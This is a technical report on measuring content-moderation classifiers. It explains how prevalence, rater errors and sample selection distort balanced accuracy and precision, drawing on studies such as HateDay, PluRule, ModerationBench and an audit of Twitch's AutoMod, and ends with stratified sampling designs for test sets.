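Raters also make plain mistakes, and on a representative sample even a few can ruin a measurement. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.95, so its true balanced accuracy is 0.925. The raters recognise every violation but also mark 1% of harmless comments as violations.

In 10,000 comments at 1% prevalence, there are 100 violations and 9,900 harmless comments. The raters mislabel 99 of the harmless comments as violations, so about half of the 199 comments labeled as violations are harmless. The classifier flags 90 of the real violations and, at its usual false positive rate of 5%, about 5 of the mislabeled comments. Its measured TPR is therefore 95 out of 199, or 0.48. Measured TNR stays at 0.95, and measured balanced accuracy drops to 0.71.

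With e for the share of harmless comments that raters wrongly mark, the general formula is:

measured TPR = (π × TPR + (1 − π) × e × (1 − TNR)) / (π + (1 − π) × e)

| Prevalence | Real violations among the reference positives | Measured TPR | Measured balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 0.7% (the HateDay average) | 41% | 0.40 | 0.68 |

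The quality of the classifier and the raters is the same in every row, so the change in prevalence alone explains why balanced accuracy falls by more than 0.2 between a half-and-half test set and a random sample. Balanced accuracy is unaffected by prevalence only if the reference labels are correct. AUC has the same problem. If half of the reference positives are really harmless comments, a true AUC of 0.98 would be measured as about 0.74.

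An error rate of 1% is not pessimistic. In the news dataset that Yue and Vance used, a single rater flagged 6.5% of the comments that the other raters considered non-toxic, although some of those flags would be differences of opinion rather than errors.

Overlooked violations distort the results far less in a random sample. If the raters missed 20% of violations but made no other errors, then at 1% prevalence only 20 violations would be labeled harmless, along with 9,900 comments that really are harmless, and measured TNR would fall from 0.950 to 0.948. At 50% prevalence, the same miss rate would lower it to 0.81.

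These calculations assume that the classifier's errors are independent of the raters' errors. Among both harmless comments and violations, the classifier is no more likely to be wrong about the ones that raters mislabeled. In practice, raters and classifiers may misjudge the same kinds of comments, such as those containing dialect or friendly swearing. Suppose that the classifier still flags 5% of harmless comments overall, but that these include half of the 99 that raters wrongly marked as violations. Measured balanced accuracy at 1% prevalence is then 0.83. If they include all 99, it is 0.95, which is higher than the true value, whereas independent label errors make the measured value too low.

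### When moderators disagree

Moderators on the same team often contradict one another, so a site's own moderation log can be an inconsistent source of labels for its rules. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of public logs from 24 Reddit communities, with about 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. About one decision in seven belonged to a case in which two moderators, human or automated, had made opposite decisions.

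That share may not apply to other communities, because these 24 chose to publish their logs and most of them discuss politics or other controversial subjects. It may also understate how often moderators would disagree if asked, because the logs contain fewer than 1.2 decisions per comment, which means most comments received only one.

Some disputed moderation decisions are simply mistakes. For example, an automated filter enforcing a ban on transgender topics removed a comment containing the words "too entrenched in education" because "entrenched" contains "tren". Other disputes concern trolling, where the decision depends on what the writer intended and there may be no agreed answer. A test set that takes its labels from a moderation log should treat these two kinds of dispute differently.

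Removal is also a poor sign that a particular comment broke a rule. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put the whole thread under review. Counting every removed comment as a violation would label many harmless ones as positives, an error that does the most damage when violations are rare.

Alipour and colleagues gave six language models each community's description and rules along with a comment, and treated the last decision in the log as correct. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.59 where a person had typically overruled a bot. Where human moderators had contradicted one another, it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. But the last decision may only reflect the opinion of whoever reviewed the comment last. When one human moderator reversed another, the second had on average only 51 days more experience,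 which is little reason to treat the second decision as correct.

### Rules that belong to one community

Reddit's communities write their own rules, which makes them a hard test for any classifier trained on one general idea of harm. For *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues collected 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules from 1,989 communities. A model has to name the rule that a comment breaks or answer that it breaks none. Even with its reasoning set to high, GPT-5.2 did only slightly better than a trivial baseline. According to Mazzoni and Failla, its best result was 57.7%, while always answering "no rules broken" would get 50%.

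GPT-5.2's results varied widely by type of rule. It was right on 69% of the comments in pairs about civility, 63% for self-promotion, 53% for hate speech and 44% for reposts. Many communities ask for civility in similar terms, so a model has plenty of relevant text to learn from. Whether something is a repost depends on what others posted earlier, which the comment may not reveal. *Asking for It*, which presents a model that picks the applicable rule from a community's full list, adds that rules change over time and that moderators enforce them inconsistently. Inconsistent enforcement limits the score a model could get even if it interpreted every rule correctly.

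Deciding whether a comment breaks any rule is easier than naming the rule. Mazzoni and Failla tested this on six large PluRule communities, including one for Excel users and one for trading Pokémon. Half of PluRule's comments are violations, so plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy. In their version of HateModerate, 59% of the sentences are violations, so the balanced accuracies below are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Mazzoni and Failla report.

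| What the model received | Jev, PluRule | Laya, PluRule | Jev, HateModerate | Laya, HateModerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Up to five similar past decisions | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

When given Facebook's written policy, Laya flagged all 3,302 HateModerate test sentences, so its recall was 100% and its true negative rate was 0. Its F1 was 0.74. Jev caught 98% of the violations but also flagged about two thirds of the harmless sentences. Zheng and colleagues had selected many of the harmless sentences because they resembled hateful ones, so both models might do better on ordinary comments.

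Past decisions helped Jev more than written rules did. This fits the idea that a moderation team's decisions reflect more than its written rules, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. On PluRule, models given only past decisions could choose only among the rules that appeared in them, which made Jev more likely to answer that no rule was broken. On HateModerate, the examples came from the same written dataset as the test sentences, so they could also teach a model the dataset's writing style. When Mazzoni and Failla replaced the policy names in the examples with meaningless codes, Jev's balanced accuracy rose further, to 0.81. Facebook's names for its policies had apparently led Jev to flag more harmless sentences.

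### More detailed definitions

Berlin and Swanda of Cisco argue that raters disagree largely because definitions are too short. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with required elements, exceptions and worked examples. To write it, they have several language models label the same conversations and look for disagreements. Each disagreement points to a question the definition leaves open, such as whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment. A language model drafts a ruling, a person accepts or changes it, and they add the ruling to the definition.

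On chatbot conversations, this reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with a one-paragraph definition. The models also agreed more often than people who had read the same document. For non-violent crime, three models were not unanimous on 8% of conversations, compared with 30% for three human annotators. For harassment, the figures were 3.8% for the models and 4.3% for the annotators. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often put a conversation in a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without applying the definition.

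Raters can agree and still be wrong. Three raters who judged exactly as Laya did would have agreed on every sentence in HateModerate, including any that Laya mislabeled. A long definition also has to be the site's own, because otherwise it only makes raters more consistent in applying somebody else's rule.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, based on a real platform's policy. It tested language models on ModerationBench, a set of Bluesky posts, many with images. With only a short description of each label, the models flagged far more random posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules on each label's scope and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Much of the apparent over-flagging therefore came from models misinterpreting the rules, which an operator can correct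 without retraining.

This remedy worked less well for a model trained on a fixed list of harms. Llama Guard improved from flagging 11.5% of random posts under its own categories to 7.5% under Bluesky's policy, but a general-purpose model from the same family still did better with that policy. A developer who expects to change the rules should probably start from a general-purpose model.

A detailed policy didn't settle every case either. Two of the researchers looked at posts on which two models had reached different verdicts under the full policy, and judged which verdict was better. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the researchers preferred the same verdict in only 40% of cases. These posts were deliberately chosen as the hardest, and the human annotators' kappa on the whole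 benchmark was 0.81.

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, treat the remaining disagreement as information worth keeping. In their data, five raters used written criteria with examples to grade Instagram comments as not bullying, mild, moderate or severe. Among 9,553 comments that a majority considered bullying, all five raters chose the same grade for only 4.1%. Because the raters had instructions, Bisharat and colleagues conclude that the task is subjective. Berlin and Swanda would presumably reply that the instructions were too short or that the raters didn't follow them. The 4.1% exaggerates the problem for a site that only decides whether to remove a comment, because raters who choose different grades can still agree that it is bullying.

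Whether disagreement between raters is an error depends on the question. A newspaper can decide whether readers may complain about its moderators, and once it has written that rule, a rater who votes against it is wrong. But a written rule cannot establish how severe most people find an insult, and for that question the spread of votes is a better label than the majority's choice.

A site that discards the raters' votes can't rely on the classifier's confidence to replace them. The model that Yadav tested was often highly confident on sarcastic comments that raters disagreed about, and its confidence identified contested comments no better than chance. When it gave comments from ordinary traffic a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only about half of the raters, on average, agreed that they were.

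Training a model to reflect the spread of raters' votes, rather than only the majority label, takes little extra work. Bisharat and colleagues found that adjusting an existing model's probabilities after training was enough to make them resemble that spread, and that retraining added little. On a separate irony dataset, a model that predicted the spread matched both men's and women's judgments better than one trained on majority labels. It did not narrow the gap between the two groups, because a single prediction for each comment can't match both groups where they differ.

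## Measured performance on random samples and on selected posts

Most of the evidence on how classifiers handle random samples concerns hate speech on Twitter. Tonneau and colleagues tested models available in 2024 on HateDay, the 240,000 random tweets from one day in 2022. The models were Perspective, the most downloaded open classifiers for each language, and two small language models. Their mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on a sample of existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

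They conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate performance on real tweets. This is clearly true for precision, but these three averages don't show whether the models are also worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones.

### Average precision at different prevalences

A classifier that scores tweets at random has an average precision equal to the share of hateful tweets in the set, because its precision is the same at every threshold. That share is about 69% in the English HateCheck and 0.7% in HateDay, so the HateCheck result is 18 points above chance and the HateDay result is 13 times chance. *NAIJAHATE*, a similar study of Nigerian tweets (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), reports a share of 31% for English academic datasets.

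To compare the two average precisions, suppose again that hateful and harmless texts have normally distributed scores with the same spread. An average precision of 0.87 at HateCheck's prevalence then corresponds to an AUC of about 0.77. A classifier with that AUC would have an average precision of about 0.03 at 0.7% prevalence. The measured average precision of 0.094 is about three times as high and corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86.

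This calculation is rough because real scores are not normally distributed and the averages cover different languages (HateCheck has no Indonesian or Turkish version). But it suggests that the models separated hate from other text at least as well on random tweets as on HateCheck. That is plausible because every harmless HateCheck case resembles hate, unlike most random tweets.

Comparing models within each test set avoids the problem, because prevalence is then the same for every model. The table gives average precision for English, with 95% intervals for the random tweets.

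| English classifier | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on DynaHate | 98.7% | 4.2% ± 2.2 |
| Perspective | 95.1% | 10.1% ± 3.5 |
| BERTweet hate-speech model | 82.2% | 9.0% ± 3.9 |
| DehateBERT | 75.0% | 7.2% ± 4.4 |
| BERT trained on HateXplain | 74.3% | 2.5% ± 1.0 |
| IMSyPP hate-speech model | 65.9% | 0.6% ± 0.2 |
| Random scores | 68.8% | 0.4% |

The model trained on DynaHate is almost perfect on HateCheck but ranks fourth on random tweets. Both DynaHate and HateCheck consist of text that people wrote to expose a classifier's weaknesses. A developer who chose by HateCheck would prefer this model to Perspective, whose average precision on random tweets is more than twice as high. However, the English sample contains only about 80 hateful tweets, and the two models' intervals nearly touch. The worst model on HateCheck is also the worst on random tweets, and it does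 little better than random scores on either set.

### Balanced accuracy on random tweets

Tonneau and colleagues don't report balanced accuracy for HateDay, but we can estimate it from their review curve. The curve shows how much of the hate human moderators would see if they read only the tweets that a model scores highest. In most samples, moderators who read the top 10% would see 70% to 90% of the hate.

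Hateful tweets are 0.7% of the total, so with a TPR of 0.80, the model correctly flags 0.56% of all tweets. It flags 10% of all tweets, so the other 9.44% are false positives. Since 99.3% of tweets aren't hateful, the false-positive rate is 9.44 divided by 99.3, or 9.5%, and TNR is 0.905. Balanced accuracy is 0.85, and precision is 0.56 divided by 10, or about 6%.

The same calculation works for *NAIJAHATE* and for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up to HateDay. All columns to the right of TPR in the table below are calculated from rounded figures, using the average prevalence for HateDay.

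| Sample | Share flagged | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateDay, most samples | 1% | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 14% to 28% |
| HateDay, most samples | 10% | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 5% to 6% |
| NaijaHate | 1% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 10% |
| NaijaHate | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1% |
| 2026 follow-up | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 5% |

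A balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.90 is respectable. In the audit of commercial services, Perspective scored between 0.62 and 0.88 on the three sets of human-written text. The Turkish sample is an exception, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.65, since reading 10% of its tweets catches only 40% of the hate. Perspective was the better of the models on that sample, although it does not officially support Turkish.

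The choice of threshold affects performance as much as the choice of model. On HateDay, flagging the top 1% of tweets instead of the top 10% lowers balanced accuracy by about 0.2, because the model misses far more hate and its true negative rate (TNR) rises only slightly. A site doesn't need labelled comments to set a threshold that flags 10% of them, so it could get the higher balanced accuracy if it has the staff to read that many. For English, 10% of the day's tweets would have been 5.1 million.

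These estimates are somewhat generous because Tonneau and colleagues picked the best model for each sample by its results on that same sample. The samples also contain few hateful tweets, as few as 31 for Kenya.

NaijaHate has the same weakness. Its random sample of about 30,000 tweets contains only 49 hateful ones, so the TPR of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.73. The researchers trained classifiers on about 4,000 Nigerian tweets selected by keyword or by a model's score. The best classifier had an average precision of 83% to 90% on selected tweets and 34% on random ones. Here too, most of the drop could come from prevalence. Half of the tweets in one selected set were hateful, compared with 0.16% of the random ones, so 34% is about 200 times the average precision expected from ranking the random tweets by chance.

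The follow-up study used Twitter's own policy to label 540,000 tweets from the same day as HateDay, and found 0.29% of them hateful on average across languages. Half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of all tweets with the highest scores. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model than those in the first study, reached high recall only at very low precision.

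Tonneau and colleagues conclude that AI can't reliably classify hate but can rank it well enough for human reviewers to use. The first conclusion follows almost entirely from how rare hate is. At this prevalence, to catch half of the hateful tweets with 50% precision, a classifier must wrongly flag no more than 15 in every 10,000 harmless ones (a TNR of 0.9985). Few classifiers come close to that, regardless of the text they were trained on.

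### Errors on random tweets

Much of the low precision on HateDay comes from tweets that are offensive but attack no protected group. On average, these made up 32% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. In five of the 12 samples, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking.

Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the sample. If a sample has 100 offensive tweets and 10 hateful ones, a classifier that flags 20% of the offensive tweets and 80% of the hateful ones makes 20 wrong flags and 8 correct ones. Its precision is then at most 0.29, even if it never flags an ordinary tweet. On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and offensive items, the same classifier would have a precision of 0.80.

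Whether these flags are errors depends on the rule, and many of them would be correct on a site that bans all insults.

Other false positives quoted hateful remarks without endorsing them or differed from a hateful sentence by only a few letters. Some were replies that may well have been hateful, but the annotators could not tell without seeing the rest of the conversation.

The best models ranked some hateful tweets outside the top 1%. Attacks on political groups were overrepresented among these tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in seven. Tweets on which the three annotators disagreed were also overrepresented. Political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German sample. For two thirds of the samples, it was much rarer in academic datasets than in real tweets, so classifiers trained on those datasets had few examples of it.

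Tonneau and colleagues tried to measure the effect of subpopulation shift. For each language or country, they compared the groups that academic datasets focus on with the groups that people attacked in random tweets. Average precision tended to be higher where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data showed no significant relationship with performance.

The first correlation is based on 12 data points, and average precision also depends on prevalence. India, where the match was good, had an average precision of 42.9%, compared with 12.3% in the United States. But 1.7% of Indian tweets were hateful, and only 0.5% of American ones. If classifiers separated hateful tweets from others equally well in both countries, the higher prevalence alone could make average precision about two and a half times as high in India, leaving a smaller difference for the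 choice of targets to explain.

The definition matters too, because HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate and many other hate-speech rules don't.

### One model on four selections of posts

ModerationBench shows how much the selection of posts can change a score when none of the text was written for a test. It consists of Bluesky posts, many with images and a lot of adult content, so its scores say little about how well these models would moderate text comments. Its design is still useful, because Majumdar and colleagues collected four sets of about 1,000 posts from one platform and labelled them under one policy:

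- Random posts, drawn uniformly from everything that users posted between March and December 2025.
- Moderated posts, which Bluesky's own system had already labelled, balanced across nine kinds of violation.
- Near-moderated posts, which Bluesky had left alone but which closely resembled the moderated ones.
- Safe posts, from verified accounts of news media, universities, governments and similar organisations.

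The paper reports precision, recall and F1. Together with the share of unsafe posts in each set, these are enough to calculate TNR. If π is that share, then:

FPR = π × recall × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − π))

On moderated posts, where π is 0.837, Gemini 3.5 Flash has a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.88. Its false-positive rate is therefore 0.68, its TNR is 0.32 and its balanced accuracy is 0.65. The table gives the results for all four sets when the model received Bluesky's full policy. TNR and balanced accuracy are calculated from rounded figures, except that the paper reports directly that Gemini flagged no safe posts.

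| Set | Unsafe posts | TPR | TNR | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Safe | 0% | – | 1.00 | – | – |

Gemini has a much higher F1 on moderated posts than on random ones, but a much lower balanced accuracy. The higher prevalence among moderated posts would alone have raised F1 from 0.60 to about 0.80 if Gemini's error rates had stayed the same as on the random posts.

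Balanced accuracy is low because Gemini flagged about 110 of the 163 moderated posts that human annotators judged to be safe. Bluesky's system had already flagged all 163, so they are unusually hard. Rounding in the published figures means balanced accuracy on this set could be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.66, which doesn't change the conclusion.

A developer could also get a far higher score from the same collection. Many test sets take their positives from a moderation log and their negatives from a reputable source. Pairing the unsafe moderated posts with the safe posts would give Gemini a TPR of 0.97, a TNR of 1.00 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.985. The same model can therefore score 0.65 or about 0.985 depending on the choice of posts, compared with 0.83 on random posts.

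Gemini caught 97% of the unsafe posts that Bluesky had already found, but only 67% of those in the random sample. The posts Bluesky found are balanced across nine labels, six of which mainly cover sexual, violent or self-harm content. The unsafe posts in the random sample may include more rude text, which the annotators found harder to judge.

Bluesky's own system is an extreme case because the moderated set contains only posts that it flagged. This gives it an F1 of 0.91 on that set, almost the same as Gemini's, but a balanced accuracy of 0.50. On random posts, it flagged no safe posts but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.56.

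The random set contains few unsafe posts, so its results are imprecise. The paper gives the share of unsafe posts as 2.7% in one place and 2.4% in another, and the recall figures are consistent with 24 unsafe posts. Gemini's balanced accuracy is 0.83 with either share. If Gemini caught 16 of 24 unsafe posts, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval for its balanced accuracy of about 0.73 to 0.90.

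That uncertainty affects the choice between models. The next table assumes 24 unsafe posts among 1,000. "Examples" means the model received short definitions of the labels and typical past decisions instead of the full policy.

| Model and guidance | Unsafe posts caught | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, policy | 16 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4, policy | 16 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
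| Gemma 4, examples | 22 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6, policy | 14 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6, examples | 21 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4, policy | 20 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Mistral, policy | 21 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Gemini has the highest F1 because it flags few safe posts. Mistral flags nearly six times as many safe posts, but it also catches five more unsafe posts, so its balanced accuracy is much higher. For GPT-5.6, replacing the policy with examples hardly changes F1 but raises balanced accuracy by 0.13. Each of these differences depends on five to seven posts, so a second random sample could easily change the order.

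### Twitch's AutoMod on real and synthetic text

A moderation system can also do badly on every kind of test text. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the filter Twitch offers its streamers. They had bots post more than 100,000 comments from four datasets to private channels and recorded which ones AutoMod blocked at its strictest setting.

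Two of the datasets, SBIC and the Implicit Hate Corpus, contain real posts, and the other two, DynaHate and ToxiGen, are synthetic. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the published rates.

| Dataset | Source of the text | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real posts | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real posts | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| DynaHate | Human annotators | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
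| ToxiGen | Language model | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

AutoMod performs close to chance on all four, so these results show no gap between written and real text. It fails in almost exactly the same way on ToxiGen as on the Implicit Hate Corpus, missing hate that contains no offensive words. A site that had tested AutoMod on ToxiGen alone would have found this problem.

Shukla and colleagues confirmed the cause by editing 110 real, hateful SBIC posts that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had let through. When they replaced the names of groups with slurs for those groups, AutoMod blocked all 110. It also blocked 98.5% of harmless sentences, such as educational remarks, that GPT-4o had written around sensitive words, and 89.5% at a more lenient setting. Small changes to the spelling or punctuation of offensive phrases reduced the share blocked from 100% to as little as 4%.

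AutoMod's TPR is highest and its TNR lowest on DynaHate. About 73% of the harmless DynaHate entries that AutoMod blocked contained profanity, which suggests that offensive words are common in both of the dataset's classes. Judged by F1, AutoMod would appear to perform best on this dataset, at 0.47 compared with 0.12 to 0.26 on the others, even though its decisions there are no better than chance.

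On this material, seven open language models given Twitch's guidelines and no examples reached F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.79, while AutoMod scored 0.34.

In the audit, messages with certain slurs disappeared before they reached AutoMod, apparently because Twitch had already blocked them, so the table may understate how much Twitch's filters catch as a whole. None of the four datasets is a random sample or comes from Twitch chat, so the low TPR on implicit hate is a poor guide to how much of the abuse on an actual channel AutoMod would miss, which depends on how much of that abuse contains slurs.

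### Transfer between web datasets

Classifiers trained on one collection of real posts also tend to do worse on another, so the use of written test items can't be the only cause of the gap. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, describe an early study by Swamy and colleagues, who trained and tested models across four English datasets. Macro-F1 fell by 2 to 30 points when a model was tested on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko later attributed such drops to differences in topic, which arise from how the datasets were collected, and to differences in how the datasets define offensive content.

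*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports limited progress since then. Transfer was not poor for the best models trained on *PersonaHate*, but none of the benchmarks used to test them was a random sample.

NaijaHate reports that a model trained on HateXplain had an average precision of 84.2% on other HateXplain posts but only 51.8% on Nigerian tweets that several classifiers had scored highly. Half of those tweets were hateful, so random scores would have given about 50%. The rarity of hateful tweets might explain the model's 0.6% on random tweets, but it can't explain the 51.8%. One cause was that the model gave very high scores to tweets with a common Hausa greeting, which contains a word spelled like an antisemitic slur in American English.

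Ren and colleagues tried to separate the effects of a new dataset and a new language. They trained a multilingual model on OLID, a set of English posts labelled for offensive language, and tested it on MLMA, which has English, French and Arabic posts. They attributed the drop in performance on English posts to the change of dataset, and any further drop on French and Arabic posts to the change of language. The change of dataset accounted for far more of the drop.

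Part of that loss again comes from a change in class proportions. About a third of OLID's posts are offensive, compared with 88% of the English posts in MLMA, whose creators found posts by searching for words about identity. Macro-F1 depends on these proportions, so a classifier with a TPR and a TNR of 0.80 on both datasets would have a macro-F1 of about 0.78 on OLID and 0.68 on MLMA. Ren and colleagues also found that transfer across languages depended more on class balance in the new data than on how different the languages were.

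Training on a few labelled posts from the new dataset can recover some of the lost performance. But when Ren and colleagues trained the model further on those posts alone, its performance on the original task fell four to nine times as much as when they trained it on both datasets together.

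## Sampling and labelling web comments for a test set

As the Bluesky results showed, a classifier's score can depend heavily on which posts go into the test. A site that wants to know how a classifier will do on its own comments must therefore decide which comments the result should describe, draw a sample of them and have people label it. It must then weight each label by the number of comments it represents and estimate how far off the result could be.

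### Defining the population

The population is the full set of comments that the result describes. A tester should record the site, the period, the languages, and whether the comments were collected before or after moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that it specifies neither the measure nor the test data, so each platform could choose whichever make it look best. They argue for reporting precision and recall.

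A sample drawn after moderation contains only the violations that moderators missed. To avoid this, researchers have saved Reddit comments as users posted them and checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) used such data from 97 large communities in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*. They estimate that moderators removed only about one violation in twenty in 2016 and early 2017, so sampling before rather than after moderation would have made little difference there. It would make a large difference on a newspaper site that holds every comment for approval.

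The sample can also be drawn from views instead of comments. Wei and colleagues note that Facebook's published figures on violations come from a sample of content that people saw. Sampling views suits a test of what readers encounter, but if the concern is wrongful removals, the site should sample comments.

Filters that seem like routine cleaning also change the population of comments. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021), a study of Reddit moderators, excluded comments shorter than 50 characters to get a clearer signal for text analysis. In a test set, the same filter would remove most one-line insults.

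### What a random sample costs

In a simple random sample, every comment has the same chance of selection, so the labels need no weights. But this method is expensive when violations are rare. At 1% prevalence, finding 200 violations requires labelling about 20,000 comments, and at the HateDay average of 0.7%, it requires nearly 29,000. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, paid about $5,000 to have three online workers label each of 9,667 tweets. At that rate, labelling 20,000 comments would cost about $10,000.

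The number of violations matters so much because balanced accuracy gives TPR half the weight, however few comments it rests on. The standard error is:

SE = ½ × √( TPR × (1 − TPR) / n_pos + TNR × (1 − TNR) / n_neg )

n_pos and n_neg are the numbers of violations and harmless comments in the sample, and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Suppose 1,000 comments include 27 violations, and a classifier has a TPR of 0.67 and a TNR of 0.99. The first term under the root is 0.0082 and the second is 0.00001. The standard error is 0.045, so the interval is about ±0.09, and nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the TPR, which is measured on only 27 violations.

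For a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95, at 1% prevalence:

| Violations in the sample | Comments to label | 95% interval for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | ±0.08 |
| 50 | 5,000 | ±0.06 |
| 100 | 10,000 | ±0.04 |
| 200 | 20,000 | ±0.03 |

Comparing two classifiers takes fewer labels if both are tested on the same comments. If one catches 160 of 200 violations and the other catches 150 of a separate 200, the difference in TPR is 0.05 ± 0.08, which could easily be chance. When both are tested on the same 200 violations, only those on which they disagree add uncertainty. If the first classifier alone catches 15 and the second alone catches 5, the difference is 0.05 ± 0.04.

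### Labelling more of the likely violations

Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed by dividing the comments into groups, called strata, and labelling a larger share of the comments in groups where violations are common. For example, if a classifier flags 5,000 of 100,000 comments, raters might label 500 of the flagged comments and 500 of the other 95,000.

| Stratum | Comments | Labelled | Violations found | Comments per label | Estimated violations |
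|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 500 | 5 | 190 | 950 |

The classifier catches about 1,000 of 1,950 violations when each labelled comment is weighted by the number of comments it represents. Each of the 100 labelled violations it caught represents 10 comments, while each of the 5 it missed represents 190. If every label counted equally, the classifier would seem to catch 100 of 105 violations.

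| | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Weighted | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

The unweighted TPR is far too high and the unweighted TNR is far too low, and the two balanced accuracies nearly agree only because these errors happen to offset each other. If the raters had found one violation among the unflagged comments instead of five, the unweighted balanced accuracy would be 0.77 and the weighted one 0.90.

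Even the weighted result is uncertain, because it depends on the five violations found among 500 labelled comments that the classifier had not flagged. The true share of violations among unflagged comments could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, so the classifier may have missed as few as 310 violations or as many as 2,200. TPR could therefore be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.76, and balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.86. If a rater relabelled just one harmless comment as a violation, TPR would fall from 0.51 to 0.47.

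Park and colleagues used this kind of design on Reddit. They trained one classifier per community and flagged a comment if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers would have removed it. About one in five flagged comments were violations, compared with 1% of a sample of unflagged ones. They describe the flagging as having a recall of 0.99, which mistakes the share of unflagged comments that were violations for the share of violations that went unflagged. In one resample of a video community, the system flagged 25% of comments. At the rates above, flagged violations were 5% of all comments (0.25 × 0.2) and unflagged violations were 0.75% (0.75 × 0.01), so recall was about 0.87. The error doesn't affect their estimate of how common violations are, because that estimate includes the unflagged ones.

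They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, redrawing their comments and labels at random 1,000 times, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculating the result each time. For 2016, they estimated that 6.25% of the comments left online were violations, with a 95% interval from 5.36% to 7.13%. Using half as many labels widened the interval from 1.8 percentage points to 2.6. A tester can do the same for balanced accuracy by redrawing within each stratum.

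In the invented example, splitting the labels evenly between the strata was a poor choice. For the most precise TPR, the number of labels in a stratum of N comments, a share p of them violations, should be proportional to:

c × N × √( p × (1 − p) )

where c is 1 − TPR for flagged strata and TPR for unflagged ones. This gives 167 labels to the flagged comments and 833 to the rest. A further gain is possible if the classifier's scores can split the unflagged comments. The last row below assumes that 10,000 of them have middling scores and contain 700 of the 950 missed violations.

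| How 1,000 labels are spent | 95% interval for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | ±0.11 |
| 500 flagged, 500 not flagged | ±0.11 |
| 167 flagged, 833 not flagged | ±0.09 |
| 210 flagged, 282 middling scores, 508 low scores | ±0.07 |

The even split found five times as many violations as a simple random sample would, but it estimates balanced accuracy no better. It estimates precision much better, at 0.20 ± 0.04, because a random sample would include only about 50 flagged comments. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) reached a similar conclusion about plain accuracy. Stratified sampling there cut the variance of the estimate by more than 65% in some cases. Equal allocation sometimes worked very well, but it can do worse than random sampling if the strata are badly chosen.

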